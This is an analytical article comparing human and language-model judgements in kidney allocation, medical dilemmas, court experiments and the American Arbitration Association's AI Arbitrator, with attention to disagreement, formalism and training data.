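The healthy young light drinker scored 1 and the same patient with cancer in remission scored 0.236, so the formula predicts that about 81% of people would choose the healthy one. The score measures how many people prefer a patient, not how strongly they do, so it doesn't show that saving the healthy patient is four times as important. Reward models trained on people's choices have the same limitation. The survey also didn't ask people to choose between different numbers of patients, such as two of one kind and three of another. Freedman and colleagues therefore used the scores only to break ties, never to reduce the number of transplants.

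In simulations of five years of matching, the original algorithm matched about 62% of each kind of patient. The new algorithm matched the same share overall, but matched healthy young light drinkers nearly twice as often as old heavy drinkers with cancer. The change was almost entirely among pairs with hard-to-match blood types. Replacing the scores with nearly equal ones in the same order made little difference, similar to Dawes's finding that exact weights seldom matter.

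The algorithm preserved the majority's ranking of patients but not the disagreement behind it. According to the fitted scores, about a third of people would give a kidney to a 30-year-old heavy drinker with cancer in remission before a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drinks, but the algorithm would favour the 70-year-old in every tie between them. Freedman and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and do not recommend using the weights. They write that a real exchange would need input from patients, donors and surgeons.

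### Whether people give the same answer twice

A survey can guide an algorithm only if people's answers stay stable over time. In the larger of two experiments in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), 82 people saw the same six pairs of patients up to 20 times over two weeks. They gave their usual answer about 99% of the time on easy pairs and 86% to 88% of the time on three controversial pairs.

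One of those controversial pairs split the group 53% to 47%. If everyone had chosen at random, each person would have given their more common answer only about 60% of the time. People were much more consistent than that, so most of the split probably came from lasting differences between them. For these questions at least, a developer who treated the minority's answers as noise would be discarding a considered view.

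A larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), found more instability in some cases. It analysed the answers of 404 people who completed three to five sessions. Depending on the pair of patients, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when the patients' advantages were closely balanced. Some people relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what mattered to them. A developer should ignore changes caused by tiredness and follow those that reflect what people value, but cannot tell them apart from the choices alone.

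Asking people for reasons can help to distinguish their considered opinions from their first reactions, though it can also change their answers. In the interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), two participants changed their minds about whether a patient's dependents should matter when the interviewer asked them to explain their view. A model trained on their first answers would have copied opinions that they gave up after a few minutes' thought.

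### How language models choose between patients

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, gave language models the pairs that people had judged in earlier studies, including the two by Freedman and Boerstler. The models included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Newer models have since replaced all three.

When two patients differed only in age or drinking, the models mostly agreed with most people, favouring the younger patient or the lighter drinker. They differed more over dependents. Most people favoured the patient with more dependents, while Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the one with fewer.

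The differences grew when the models had to weigh several facts at once. People generally put age before drinking, but would pass over a young patient who drank heavily and had a history of cancer. The DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. On Boerstler's controversial pairs, most models often preferred the patient most people had rejected. They gave more weight to the years of life a transplant would add and the hours a patient could work afterwards, and less to time on the waiting list.

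The models also showed far less variety. People went against the majority in 17% of their answers, compared with 0.2% to 6% for the models. Dickerson and colleagues argue that it is fair to compare one model with a crowd because a hospital would use one model for many patients, so its answers would replace many people's judgements, even though a single person would also mostly repeat the same choice.

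In another experiment, the researchers let people and models flip a coin instead of choosing a patient. People used the coin across most of the pairs, but the models hardly ever did. Offering other ways to avoid choosing, such as "I need more information", made little difference for most models. People can have several reasons for flipping a coin, including a belief that both patients deserve an equal chance. Hosseini suggested in *Who gets the kidney?*, Penn State's account of the study (Fetzer, 2026), that people may also not want to be responsible for the choice. The people in these studies had no specified medical training, so transplant doctors might use the coin less.

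### Fine-tuning on people's choices

Dickerson and colleagues then fine-tuned four smaller models on 30 choices from each of 132 people and tested them on ten more from each. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the best model, Qwen-3-14B, from 58% to 77%, and from 45% to 66% when a coin flip was also an option. Simple models fitted to the same choices did about as well, which suggests that little more could be learned from the descriptions of the patients alone.

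The fine-tuned models did flip coins, but usually not where people did. More than 60% of their coin flips came where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of people's flips. This is partly because the models' input described only the two patients, not the person choosing. If one person in five would flip a coin over a given pair, the description doesn't show which one.

Judging models by accuracy also rewards those that leave out human disagreement. Suppose 60% of people choose patient A and 40% choose patient B. A model that always chooses A will match a randomly chosen person 60% of the time. A model that chooses A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time reproduces the disagreement exactly, but matches a randomly chosen person only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Dickerson and colleagues suggest training models to match the whole distribution of human choices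 instead.

### Three kinds of pluralistic alignment

The computer scientist Taylor Sorensen and colleagues describe three ways a model could respect a range of reasonable values, an aim they call pluralistic alignment. Chandak and colleagues apply these three ways to medicine. Suppose physicians split 60–40 in favour of holding the psychiatric patient.

- **Overton pluralism** means showing the range. The model explains why some physicians would hold the patient and others would not. (The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable.)
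- **Steerable pluralism** means adapting on request. If the user says that the patient values freedom above safety, the model advises on that basis.
- **Distributional pluralism** means matching a population. Over 100 such conversations, the model recommends the hold about 60 times and discharge about 40 times.

The VALUEPRISM models came fairly close to Overton pluralism in their explanations but were far from distributional pluralism in their recommendations. Chandak and colleagues did not test steering, but they cite research suggesting it works only to a limited extent.

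### Reproduce the split, follow the patient or choose one answer?

A model that gave each answer as often as physicians do would keep the minority's view in use. It would also resemble medicine today, where a patient's advice depends partly on which doctor is on duty. But two people with the same illness and the same wishes could get opposite advice, and no one could give them a reason for the difference. The model would also repeat physicians' mistakes, such as the South Asian physicians' exaggerated fear of tuberculosis drugs. Telling the patient that physicians split 60–40, and why, would preserve the disagreement without leaving the advice to chance. However, few clinical questions have been put to enough physicians to supply these figures.

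The case for deferring to the patient is stronger when the patient bears the consequences. Someone choosing between a longer life and a more comfortable one doesn't need to know what most doctors would prefer. Mishra's *Black-box AI in Medicine* discusses the worry that an opaque model may hide which values it prioritizes, and argues that doctors and patients can still make decisions together when they use one. That requires someone to ask the patient what matters to them, which a model that goes straight to a recommendation will not do.

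Knowing what the patient wants does not always settle what to do. The VALUEPRISM cases state the wishes of the patient or of whoever speaks for them, and the physicians still disagreed. In the psychiatric case, they disagreed about whether to override those wishes. A model that adapts to its user can also adapt to the wrong user, as GPT-4 did when it argued for growth hormone in the role of the boy's specialist and against it in the role of his insurer.

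When a patient is unconscious, a model might try to predict what they would have wanted. The kidney studies offer mixed evidence on whether it could. Keswani and colleagues found that models fitted to one person's choices predicted that person better than a model fitted to everyone's, although the pooled model was also of a different type. One kind of personal model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least consistent people than for the most consistent. Dickerson and colleagues found that showing a language model a few of someone's choices was not enough to recover that person's preferences.

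Those people were also choosing between strangers, and a person's views on who deserves a kidney may reveal little about whether they would want to stay on a ventilator. The usual alternative is to ask a relative, who may also guess wrong but can recall what the patient said and explain the guess to the doctors. A prediction could reasonably inform that conversation, provided the family knows how often it is wrong for people whose preferences are hard to predict.

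The case for a single answer is strongest in kidney allocation. Every patient on the list wants the kidney, so patients' wishes can't settle who gets it. A published rule treats similar patients alike, and anyone who loses out can see why and argue for changing it. However, a majority vote does not make a rule fair. Most people in Freedman's survey would put heavy drinkers lower on the list, but a transplant authority would still have to decide whether past drinking is a legitimate reason to do so. A single answer is harder to defend when the decision is about a patient's own treatment, because two patients can choose differently without depriving anyone else of a kidney.

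### One model for every patient

Suppose 10,000 patients face a dilemma on which physicians split 60–40. If each patient sees one physician, about 4,000 will receive the minority's recommendation. If they all consult the same model and it answers consistently, either all of them or none of them will. A patient unhappy with a physician's advice can also ask another physician, but asking the same model again will usually produce the same answer.

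Chandak and colleagues call this a "deployment monoculture". They argue that it could occur even though the models they tested differed from one another about as much as the physicians did, because a patient normally encounters only the model that the hospital or app provides. It could affect spending as well as ethics. They cite research showing that physicians' beliefs about treatment predict regional differences in American health spending better than patients' preferences do. A model that favoured aggressive treatment could raise spending wherever doctors followed it. Nobody has yet measured such an effect, and it would be smaller if doctors and patients often rejected the model's advice.

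Uniform advice also has advantages. It removes the noise in physicians' decisions, and it gives critics one set of priorities to examine instead of thousands. If a hospital found that its model gave too little weight to patients' wishes, it could correct the fault for everyone at once, which it could not do with its doctors.

A hospital could consult several models and show where their answers differ, but it would have to choose which models to include and how to combine their answers, and those choices also favour some values over others. The range of views among the models might also be narrower than it looks. Pairs of VALUEPRISM models gave the same usual answer in 60% to 92% of cases, compared with 38% to 82% for pairs of physicians.

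The priorities can also change without anyone deciding to change them. Chandak and colleagues repeated the test in July 2026 with GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model than GPT-5.2. Autonomy's share rose from 6% to 12%, and the usual recommendation changed in six of the 50 cases. A hospital that switched to the newer model would give some of its patients the opposite advice. Before switching, it could run the same cases on both models and ask its physicians to review those where the recommendations differ.

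## Judges and language models given the same cases

Judges' decisions can usually be checked against an official answer, unlike those of physicians who disagree about a dilemma. A judge who disregards the law or favours a likeable defendant has officially made a mistake. Researchers have therefore given language models the same cases that real judges decided in experiments, and compared how closely the models and the judges followed the law.

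### A war-crimes appeal

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 31 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal modelled on a real one from the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A general had sent ammunition, fuel and officers' pay to an allied force in Bosnia, knowing that it was killing civilians. The trial court convicted him of aiding and abetting its crimes. On appeal, both sides agreed that he had not aimed his help at the crimes. The judges had to decide whether the law required help to be aimed at the crimes, a condition called specific direction.

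Some judges read about Ante Horvat, a Croat who expressed deep regret and later helped lead a reconciliation commission. The others read about Borislav Vuković, a Serb who told the trial court he regretted only that too few of Serbia's enemies had died. The two men had given the same kind of help to similar forces, so their characters should not have affected the verdict.

Each judge also received one of two earlier decisions by the same tribunal. One rejected the requirement of specific direction and so favoured upholding the conviction. The other described aiding and abetting as "specifically directed" acts, which favoured reversing it. Both were weak precedents, because the first concerned a commander who had helped troops of his own army and the second used the phrase only while defining a different kind of liability.

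The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, but they upheld one general's conviction at a rate 45 percentage points higher than the other's. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. The judges explained their decisions in terms of precedent, the statute and policy. In the reasons printed in the experiment's *Online Appendix* (2026), one judge mentions Horvat's remorse, but only to dismiss it.

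Spamann and Klöhn later gave the case to 91 students at elite US law schools. They report in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024) that the students' results were "diametrically opposed" to the judges'. The students responded to the precedent but not to the general's character.

### GPT-4o decides the appeal

Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave the same appeal to GPT-4o, OpenAI's most advanced model when they began. The trial judgment and precedents were too long to process with the other material, so the model worked from its own summaries of them. It received the agreed facts and both sides' briefs in full. Posner and Saran ran each version of the case 25 times. The table shows the share of decisions that upheld the conviction.

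| General | Precedent favours | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horvat (sympathetic) | Upholding | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Horvat (sympathetic) | Reversing | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Vuković (unsympathetic) | Upholding | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Vuković (unsympathetic) | Reversing | 88% | 61% | 72% |

GPT-4o upheld the conviction 98% of the time when the precedent favoured it and 76% when it did not. The general's character made no significant difference to its decisions. Posner and Saran therefore class the model and the students as formalists, who keep to rules and precedent, and the judges as realists.

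The contrast depends heavily on the first row of the table, the only one where GPT-4o differed from the judges by more than chance could easily explain. That row represents about ten judges. The second row represents six, so a single vote changes its figure by 17 points. Posner and Saran suspect these small numbers explain why the judges upheld Horvat's conviction more often when the precedent favoured him. The judges' figures include corrections to three votes to reverse that contradicted the judges' own written reasons. These corrections reduce the gap between the generals from 45 points to 37.

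Running GPT-4o 100 times measures only how consistent one model is, so the runs are not equivalent to 100 judges. When Posner and Saran repeated the runs later with the same settings, 24 of the 100 decisions changed.

The weakness of the precedents also matters, because a judge could lawfully reject either of them. One judge upheld Horvat's conviction, reasoning that the earlier court's words were "dicta", remarks not needed to decide its case. Recognising dicta is an ordinary legal skill. Another judge accepted that specific direction was not required but still acquitted Horvat, finding that his help had not contributed enough to the crimes. The defence had not argued this, and had told the court that the appeal depended only on specific direction. The judge may have thought harder about the case than the lawyers, or may have been looking for a way to acquit, and the written reasons are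 consistent with both explanations.

Judges may disregard weak precedents but follow strong ones. *Precedent and Chinese Judges* (Liu, Klöhn and Spamann, 2019) found this pattern among 48 judges in China, where the Supreme People's Court forbids courts to cite most earlier decisions. When a precedent strongly favoured the defendant, a general, 60% of the judges reversed the conviction, compared with 14% and 18% for two weaker precedents. Only 29% mentioned the precedent in their reasons. But *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann and colleagues, 2021), which tested 299 judges from seven countries and also included a strong precedent, could barely detect an effect. It estimated that precedent mattered less than legally irrelevant facts about the defendant.

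### Attempts to make the model judge like a judge

Posner and Saran tried several prompts to get GPT-4o to decide as the judges had. When they told it to predict how 25 judges would vote, it predicted 18 votes to uphold the conviction in three versions of the case and 17 in the fourth. When they told it that real judges often consider sympathy, its explanations mentioned Horvat's work for reconciliation but set it aside. Its decisions came closer to the judges' overall, but only because the precedent no longer affected the model's decisions.

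Posner and Saran also gave GPT-4o *The Case of the Speluncean Explorers*, a 1949 story by Lon Fuller in which trapped cave explorers kill and eat a companion. Five fictional judges disagree about whether the survivors are guilty of murder. GPT-4o predicted that two of these judges would uphold Horvat's conviction, two would reverse it and one would be unable to decide. But when Posner and Saran told it to decide the case using each judge's philosophy, it upheld the conviction every time. When applying legal realism, it argued that the precedent was good policy. The model could thus describe how a less rule-bound judge would decide, but it did not decide that way itself.

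GPT-4o did respond to the general's character under one prompt, which asked it to judge as a legal scholar whether the trial court had been right. It also followed the precedent more closely than before. Posner and Saran count this as a step towards the judges, but by their description the model agreed more often with the conviction of the sympathetic general, the opposite of what the judges did.

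These failures may be specific to GPT-4o, so Posner and Saran repeated the original experiment with six other models and with GPT-4o at other settings. In 12 of the 14 repetitions, the model's decisions were closer to the students' than to the judges'. The exceptions were the two runs of GPT-4.1. Some of the newer models also favoured the sympathetic general. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o missed the cues about character because it worked from summaries, but they also report that those cues appeared only in the facts and briefs, which the model received in full.

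The newest model, Gemini 3 Pro, followed the precedent more strictly than "closer to the students" suggests. Someone who always followed the precedent would differ from the judges' rates in the table by an average of 58 percentage points, and from the students' by 35. Gemini 3 Pro differed from the judges by 58 to 60 points and from the students by 33, so it must have followed the precedent almost every time. The students upheld about 60% of convictions even when the precedent favoured reversal.

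### A car accident in Kansas or Nebraska

In *Law Matters – Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) asked 61 federal judges to decide which state's law applied to a car accident. A passenger was badly hurt while a friend was driving, and a court valued her pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Nebraska law would allow the full amount, while Kansas law, as it then stood, capped it at $250,000.

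Klerman and Spamann told some judges to imagine sitting in Wyoming, whose firm rule is to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. Others had to apply South Dakota's looser standard, which favours the state with "the most significant relationship" to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both parties lived at the time. They always set the accident in one of the two states and the parties' homes in the other. They also varied which party deserved more sympathy, for example by making one a paramedic and the other a drug dealer.

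In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 the same materials as the judges. The model reached the legally correct result in all 200 runs, compared with 52% of the judges. Sympathy had no significant effect on either the model or the judges.

| Court | Correct law | Judges who applied it | GPT-5 runs that applied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (rule) | Nebraska, no cap | 7 of 8 | 50 of 50 |
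| Wyoming (rule) | Kansas, cap | 3 of 5 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota (standard) | Nebraska, no cap | 16 of 25 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota (standard) | Kansas, cap | 6 of 23 | 50 of 50 |

The judges departed from the expected answer 29 times, 26 of them under South Dakota's standard. In 17 of those 26, the judge chose Nebraska law, which allowed full compensation, when the expected answer was Kansas law. Applying Nebraska law to every case would have given the expected answer 54% of the time, slightly more often than the judges did. Posner and Saran think some of the judges were avoiding a cap they considered unjust, although the sample is too small to establish this.

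Posner and Saran also doubt that the South Dakota standard gives only one correct answer. It requires judges to consider where the injury happened as well as where the parties lived. One judge who chose Kansas noted that the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment had all taken place there. If the standard permits that reading, some of the judges' "errors" were legitimate decisions, and GPT-5 got a perfect score partly because it settled an open question the same way every time.

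Many of the judges did, however, make a clear mistake about where the driver lived. After the accident, the driver moved to the state where the case was heard, but the legal test is where the parties lived when the accident happened. In 14 of the 26 departures under the South Dakota standard, the judge's reasons contained this mistake. GPT-4o was correct in 90% of its runs, and 12 of its 21 wrong answers contained the same mistake. Seven of the 21 included the fact that Nebraska had no cap. None of the 17 judges who wrongly chose Nebraska mentioned this in their reasons, though it may have influenced them.

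Gemini 3 Pro was also correct every time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was correct in 92% of its runs, and Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 were each correct in 50%. GPT-4.1 always applied the law of the state where both people lived, so it was right in every South Dakota case and wrong in every Wyoming one. Developers have since replaced GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and nobody seems to have published a test of their successors on either case.

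### Following the law or doing justice

In both experiments, the models were told to decide as judges, and they may have taken this as an instruction to apply only the law. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) varied the instruction and compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with members of the public and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions.

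People balanced the legal rule against what seemed just in the case. Models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the rules when told to decide by justice. Having to give reasons or being shown precedents affected people's decisions but had little effect on the models'. Prompts to consider sympathy or to predict what judges would do made the models somewhat less formalist, but the models remained much more rigid than people.

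Suppose a lease lets a landlord evict anyone who pays late, and a tenant pays a day late because of an emergency operation. Someone who balances the lease against the hardship might excuse a delay of one day but not three months. Whether the delay was one day or three months, a model that behaved as Katz and Zamir describe would enforce the lease if its user told it to follow the law, and would set the lease aside if told to do justice. The user would make the most important choice, which instruction to give, before the model read the facts.

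Ori Katz's research page, *AI and the Law*, describes a similar result outside the courtroom. When one party to a contract faces real hardship, people sometimes give up their rights and even share the loss. GPT-4o almost never shared the loss and treated strict enforcement as right both legally and morally.

### Closer to the average sentence than the judges

Judges have wide discretion in sentencing and seldom agree on the exact term, so a correct answer is hard to define. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), a University of Haifa study, compared sentences from GPT, Gemini and Claude models with those of 123 retired judges in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence, using the judges' average as the benchmark. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' and were closer to that average than the judges' own were. The study concludes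 that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately than people, though it acknowledges that nobody knows the correct sentence.

A model can come close to the judges' average sentence without reading the case. Suppose five judges would impose 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 years for the same crime. Their average is 8 years, and they differ from it by 2.4 years on average. A model that always answers 9 years differs from it by only 1 year.

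Whether the average is a good target depends on why the judges differ. If some were tired or misread the file, averaging reduces noise, as it did for Goldberg's 29 psychologists. But the judge who chose 4 years may believe that long sentences do little good, and the one who chose 12 may believe that a violent crime deserves severe punishment whatever its effects. Then 8 years is a compromise that neither judge would defend. It could still be a good policy, because offenders who commit the same crime would receive the same sentence, but it settles a disagreement about punishment without anyone having argued for the result.

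### Learned wisdom or error?

Formalists can argue from these experiments that the models are better judges, at least in cases like these. They hold that a judge should apply the rules and precedents and ignore whatever the law treats as irrelevant, and the models did this more often than the judges did.

Realists reject the starting point because the people who write rules cannot foresee every case, such as Fuller's truck on a pedestal. Experienced judges learn to recognise when applying a rule would do more harm than good. On this view, a model that never departs from the rule lacks part of what makes a good judge. Posner and Saran apply the dispute to New York's bail judges, many of whom considered danger to the public although the law did not allow it. Formalists think these judges undermined the statute, whereas realists think they made an incomplete statute workable.

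The realists' general point could be right even if the departures in these experiments were mostly mistakes. The leniency towards Horvat is the hardest to defend. His regret might justify a shorter sentence, but it has no bearing on whether aiding and abetting requires specific direction. Posner and Saran note that a judge could take remorse as evidence about what Horvat had intended during the war, though no judge gave this as a reason. If sympathy did affect the verdicts, it was a bias that a model without sympathy would not have.

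Judges' reluctance to cap an injured woman's damages more plausibly reflects wisdom. A judge could openly cite the need to compensate a serious injury in full, and two judges bound by Wyoming's rule did so by invoking a public policy exception. In 2019, after Klerman and Spamann finished their experiment, the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap because it interfered with the right to a jury trial. But if a judge awards the passenger more money because he misremembers where the driver lived, he is not knowingly doing justice.

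Whether a judge will put the reason in writing therefore helps to separate the two kinds of departure. A higher court can examine an openly stated exception and accept or reject it. If a judge reaches the same result by stretching a vague standard, nobody else can tell whether the judge was wise, biased or confused. A written reason doesn't prove that the judge was wise, though, since people can find respectable arguments for what they already wanted to do.

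### What the likeness to students means

Posner and Saran think the comparison with Spamann and Klöhn's students shows that GPT-4o is a worse judge than professional judges. Their reasoning is that the model decided much as the students did, and professionals are better judges than students. To reject this conclusion, they think, we would have to say that students should replace professional judges.

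This argument generalises too quickly from one task to the whole job. Running a trial, assessing witnesses and applying a disputed precedent to agreed facts are different skills, and the experiment tested only the last. A student could be better than a judge at not being swayed by an offensive defendant and still be very bad at controlling a courtroom. Similarly, a newly trained nurse may follow a hygiene checklist more faithfully than a senior surgeon, but that doesn't mean the nurse should operate or that the surgeon is right to skip the checklist.

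The likeness between GPT-4o and the students is also limited to their verdicts. Students discussed policy in 63% of their explanations, judges in 16% and GPT-4o in none. GPT-4o mentioned precedent in 99% of its explanations, compared with about 60% for both students and judges. The students' written reasons were the least formalist of the three. Gemini 3 Pro's results suggest that newer models can follow precedent much more strictly than students do.

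The students and the model may have reached similar verdicts because neither had worked as a judge. Students learn law largely from published opinions and textbooks, which are also much of the legal material available to a language model. Posner and Saran suspect that GPT-4o absorbed the "official story" in these texts, that judges simply apply the law. If so, the model would lack whatever judges learn on the bench but never write down, whether that is tacit skill of the kind Polanyi described or a habit of favouring likeable people.

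Another possibility is that experience teaches judges to take the law less seriously. *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* is evidence against such a general effect, since the judges and lawyers it studied kept their cultural values out of their reading of statutes. Spamann and Klöhn's judges may also have learned from experience that a weak precedent deserves little weight, whereas students earn marks for finding a precedent and applying it.

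The experiments cannot show which of these explanations is right, because they compared different people instead of following the same people from law school to the bench, and the car-accident study had no students. The judges also worked under unusual conditions, with less than an hour and no clerks or colleagues to consult. One judge who upheld Horvat's conviction wrote that the trial court deserved deference because there had been too little time to study the law, and that the result might have been completely different with a normal period for review.

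### Which part of judging to copy

A developer who wanted a model to decide as judges do would have to choose whether to train it on their reasons or their decisions. Posner and Saran did not fine-tune GPT-4o on published opinions, partly because opinions leave out influences such as sympathy, so the model could not learn those influences from them. A model trained on the decisions might pick up those influences, but it would learn the judges' mistakes about the driver's home along with any sound instinct about the cap.

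A model that completely copied human judges would decide partly on sympathy or policy and then write an opinion that mentioned only the law. Posner and Saran doubt that a democracy would accept such a judge. People already accept human judges who may do the same, but they can influence who becomes a judge.

Posner and Saran tested general-purpose models, and they say their conclusions would not apply to models fine-tuned for the work, such as those trained on past awards. For general models, they suggest limiting AI to low-stakes disputes where the rules apply mechanically and people agree that they should, with human judges reviewing the decisions. People can stop agreeing, as they did over the damages cap. A model that followed the law perfectly would have cut the injured passenger's award by $500,000 whenever Kansas law applied, until a human court ruled the cap unconstitutional in 2019.

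## An AI arbitrator trained on past awards

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit founded in 1926, already uses in real disputes a system trained on past awards. Arbitration is a private alternative to court in which the parties agree to accept a neutral person's decision, called an award. American courts enforce awards and seldom overturn them, even for mistakes of law.

The system, named the AI Arbitrator, opened on 3 November 2025. According to the American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), it was at first open only to construction disputes between two parties who both opted in and agreed to do without a hearing. (The ICDR is the association's international division.)

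### How the association built it

The developers trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards and refined it with expert-labelled examples, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025). They worked with QuantumBlack, the AI arm of the consultancy McKinsey. Diana Didia, the association's head of technology, said the system was meant to "emulate human judgment".

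Construction lawyers and arbitrators tested each step. One of them, Pipkin, recalls in *From Skeptic to Steward* that the developers worked the testers' comments into the product week after week. Pipkin doubted the system at first and came to trust it, but he now sits on the panel of arbitrators for these cases, so he is hardly an outsider. The system so far described draws on past decisions, labels and something close to scored answers.

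"Trained" may mean several things here. The AI Arbitrator runs on OpenAI's models, according to Briefly's *All rise for JudgeGPT*, which quotes a report in The Verge. The American Arbitration Association's *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution* mentions carefully written prompts and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up relevant texts and adds them to the model's input. The developers may therefore have used the awards to change the model itself, or only to write prompts and choose texts. The second approach would make the system easier for the association to update, because replacing a prompt or a stored text is much simpler than retraining a model.

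### From filing to signature

Suppose a builder hires a roofing firm, which finds rotten boards under the old roof. The builder's site manager tells the roofer to replace them and confirms this in a text message. Under the contract, the builder pays for extra work only if it has approved the work in writing. The builder argues that a text message doesn't count as written approval and refuses to pay the extra $18,000.

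The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) and its public guide to the system set out what would happen next.

| Stage | What happens | Do the parties see the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Filing | The roofer files the claim and pays $2,500, and the builder agrees to the process or declines | Yes |
| Submissions | The roofer sends arguments and evidence, the builder answers and the roofer replies | Yes |
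| Summaries | The AI summarises the claims, evidence and legal authorities, and the parties comment | Yes |
| Analysis | The AI analyses each key issue, and the human arbitrator can comment | No |
| Draft award | The AI drafts an award with brief reasons, and the human arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites it | No |
| Final award | The human arbitrator signs it | Yes |

The builder has 10 business days to agree, and each submission may take another 10. The award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments. If both sides used all their time without asking for extensions, the roofer would have an award in nine weeks, plus the time for comments.

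The AI Arbitrator also chooses the human arbitrator from the association's roster. Either party can object to that person, for instance because of bias. The association will then remove the arbitrator, and the AI Arbitrator will appoint another.

By checking the summaries, the parties can catch some misreadings of the facts. If the summary left out the text message, the roofer could say so. But the roofer cannot challenge a mistake in the analysis, such as treating a text message as an oral promise, because only the human arbitrator sees the analysis. After the award, the parties can ask for corrections only of clerical, typographical or calculation errors. The arbitrator could correct $1,800 to $18,000 but could not reconsider whether the message counted as writing.

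The American Arbitration Association's public guide, *AI Arbitrator*, says that the AI does not decide cases. Under the rules, however, both parties consent to have the AI Arbitrator "make a preliminary decision", which the human arbitrator reviews and finalises. These descriptions are compatible if arbitrators reconsider the drafts, but if they nearly always sign them unchanged, the AI is in practice deciding the cases.

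### Extensions and results in 2026

In January 2026 the association added a way for respondents to file replies supporting their counterclaims, and began flagging missing material when a party doesn't take part. In March it launched the Resolution Simulator, which lets one party to a construction dispute submit documents and receive a non-binding simulated decision (American Arbitration Association, 2026). The association has since opened the AI Arbitrator to commercial cases, still limited to two parties and documents only.

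The American Arbitration Association advertises cost savings of 35% to 45% and awards 20% to 25% sooner. Its *AI Arbitrator* (2025) attributed savings of "35% or greater" and the same gain in speed to early testing, so it is hard to tell how far the current figures reflect real disputes. The figures also do not measure whether the awards are right.

Nobody seems to have published an independent test of the system. Before the launch, the law firm Travers Smith's *AI arbitrators* asked whether human reviewers would confirm or overturn the drafts, and the American Arbitration Association has published no answer. Even *The AI Arbitrator*, a supportive article on the association's website from May 2026, leaves open whether AI can yet decide any type of arbitration. It calls the system a worthwhile experiment and accepts that wider use depends on proof that it gets the right result.

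Such proof would need more than a comparison with old awards. Several arbitrators could decide the same documents-only cases without seeing a draft, and researchers could then compare the drafts with their decisions. A 20% rate of disagreement between the drafts and a given arbitrator would be unremarkable if two arbitrators also disagreed in 20% of cases, but worrying if they disagreed in only 5%.

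### What an award records

An award is a much fuller record than a radiologist's one-word report. It states what the arbitrator found, which contract terms mattered and why one side won. A model trained on the roofer's award could learn that the site manager's message was important, not just that the roofer got $18,000.

Arbitrators write awards for the parties, after they have made up their minds. Under the usual civil standard, a roofer who says a manager approved the work wins whether his story is 51% or 95% likely to be true. The award may state with equal confidence in both cases that the manager approved the work. An arbitrator who first drafted an award for the other side and then changed their mind normally leaves no trace of that draft, although it could have taught a model which considerations nearly decided the case the other way.

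Some influences on a decision are never written down. If any of the training awards followed a hearing, the arbitrator may have believed the roofer because the site manager kept changing his story under questioning, but might have written only that the roofer was "credible". A model trained on the documents and the award would then learn to link the outcome to something in the documents, even though they don't contain the reason. Restricting the AI Arbitrator to cases without witnesses means it doesn't have to judge credibility, but its training data may still include awards that depended on it.

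Settled cases are missing from the awards too. Suppose 100 roofers claim payment for extra work that builders approved by text message. In 70 of the disputes the message is clear, so the builder expects to lose and settles. The other 30 disputes involve vague messages and go to arbitration, where the roofers win 9. The awards show a success rate of 30%, though most of the 100 roofers received some payment. This is similar to the selective labels in bail records, except that here the parties determine which cases have a recorded outcome.

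The gap does little harm if new cases resemble the 30. However, a cheaper process may attract disputes that people used to settle, and someone using the Resolution Simulator may be deciding whether to settle. The model will then be used on the kinds of disputes that seldom led to an award.

Awards also contain little evidence of what makes someone a good arbitrator. *Who Picks the Arbitrator*, a Mondaq article on using algorithms to select arbitrators, warns that data from published awards and past appointments rarely show the qualities of exceptional arbitrators. For example, an arbitrator's calmness with hostile parties might help a case settle, leaving no award.

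The developers' choice of awards also matters. On the website of ACR-GNY, a New York dispute-resolution group, practitioners argued that the association should disclose how it selected the awards so that parties could challenge possible bias. If most of the 1,500 awards favored builders, a roofer would want to know whether the builders won because they had stronger cases or just because they had better lawyers.

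### Old awards and new standards

Training on past awards may also preserve outdated standards. Suppose most of the training awards date from a time when arbitrators accepted only signed paper as written approval. Building sites now rely on text messages, and many arbitrators would accept a text as approval. A model trained on the older awards would still reject texts and draft awards in the builder's favour.

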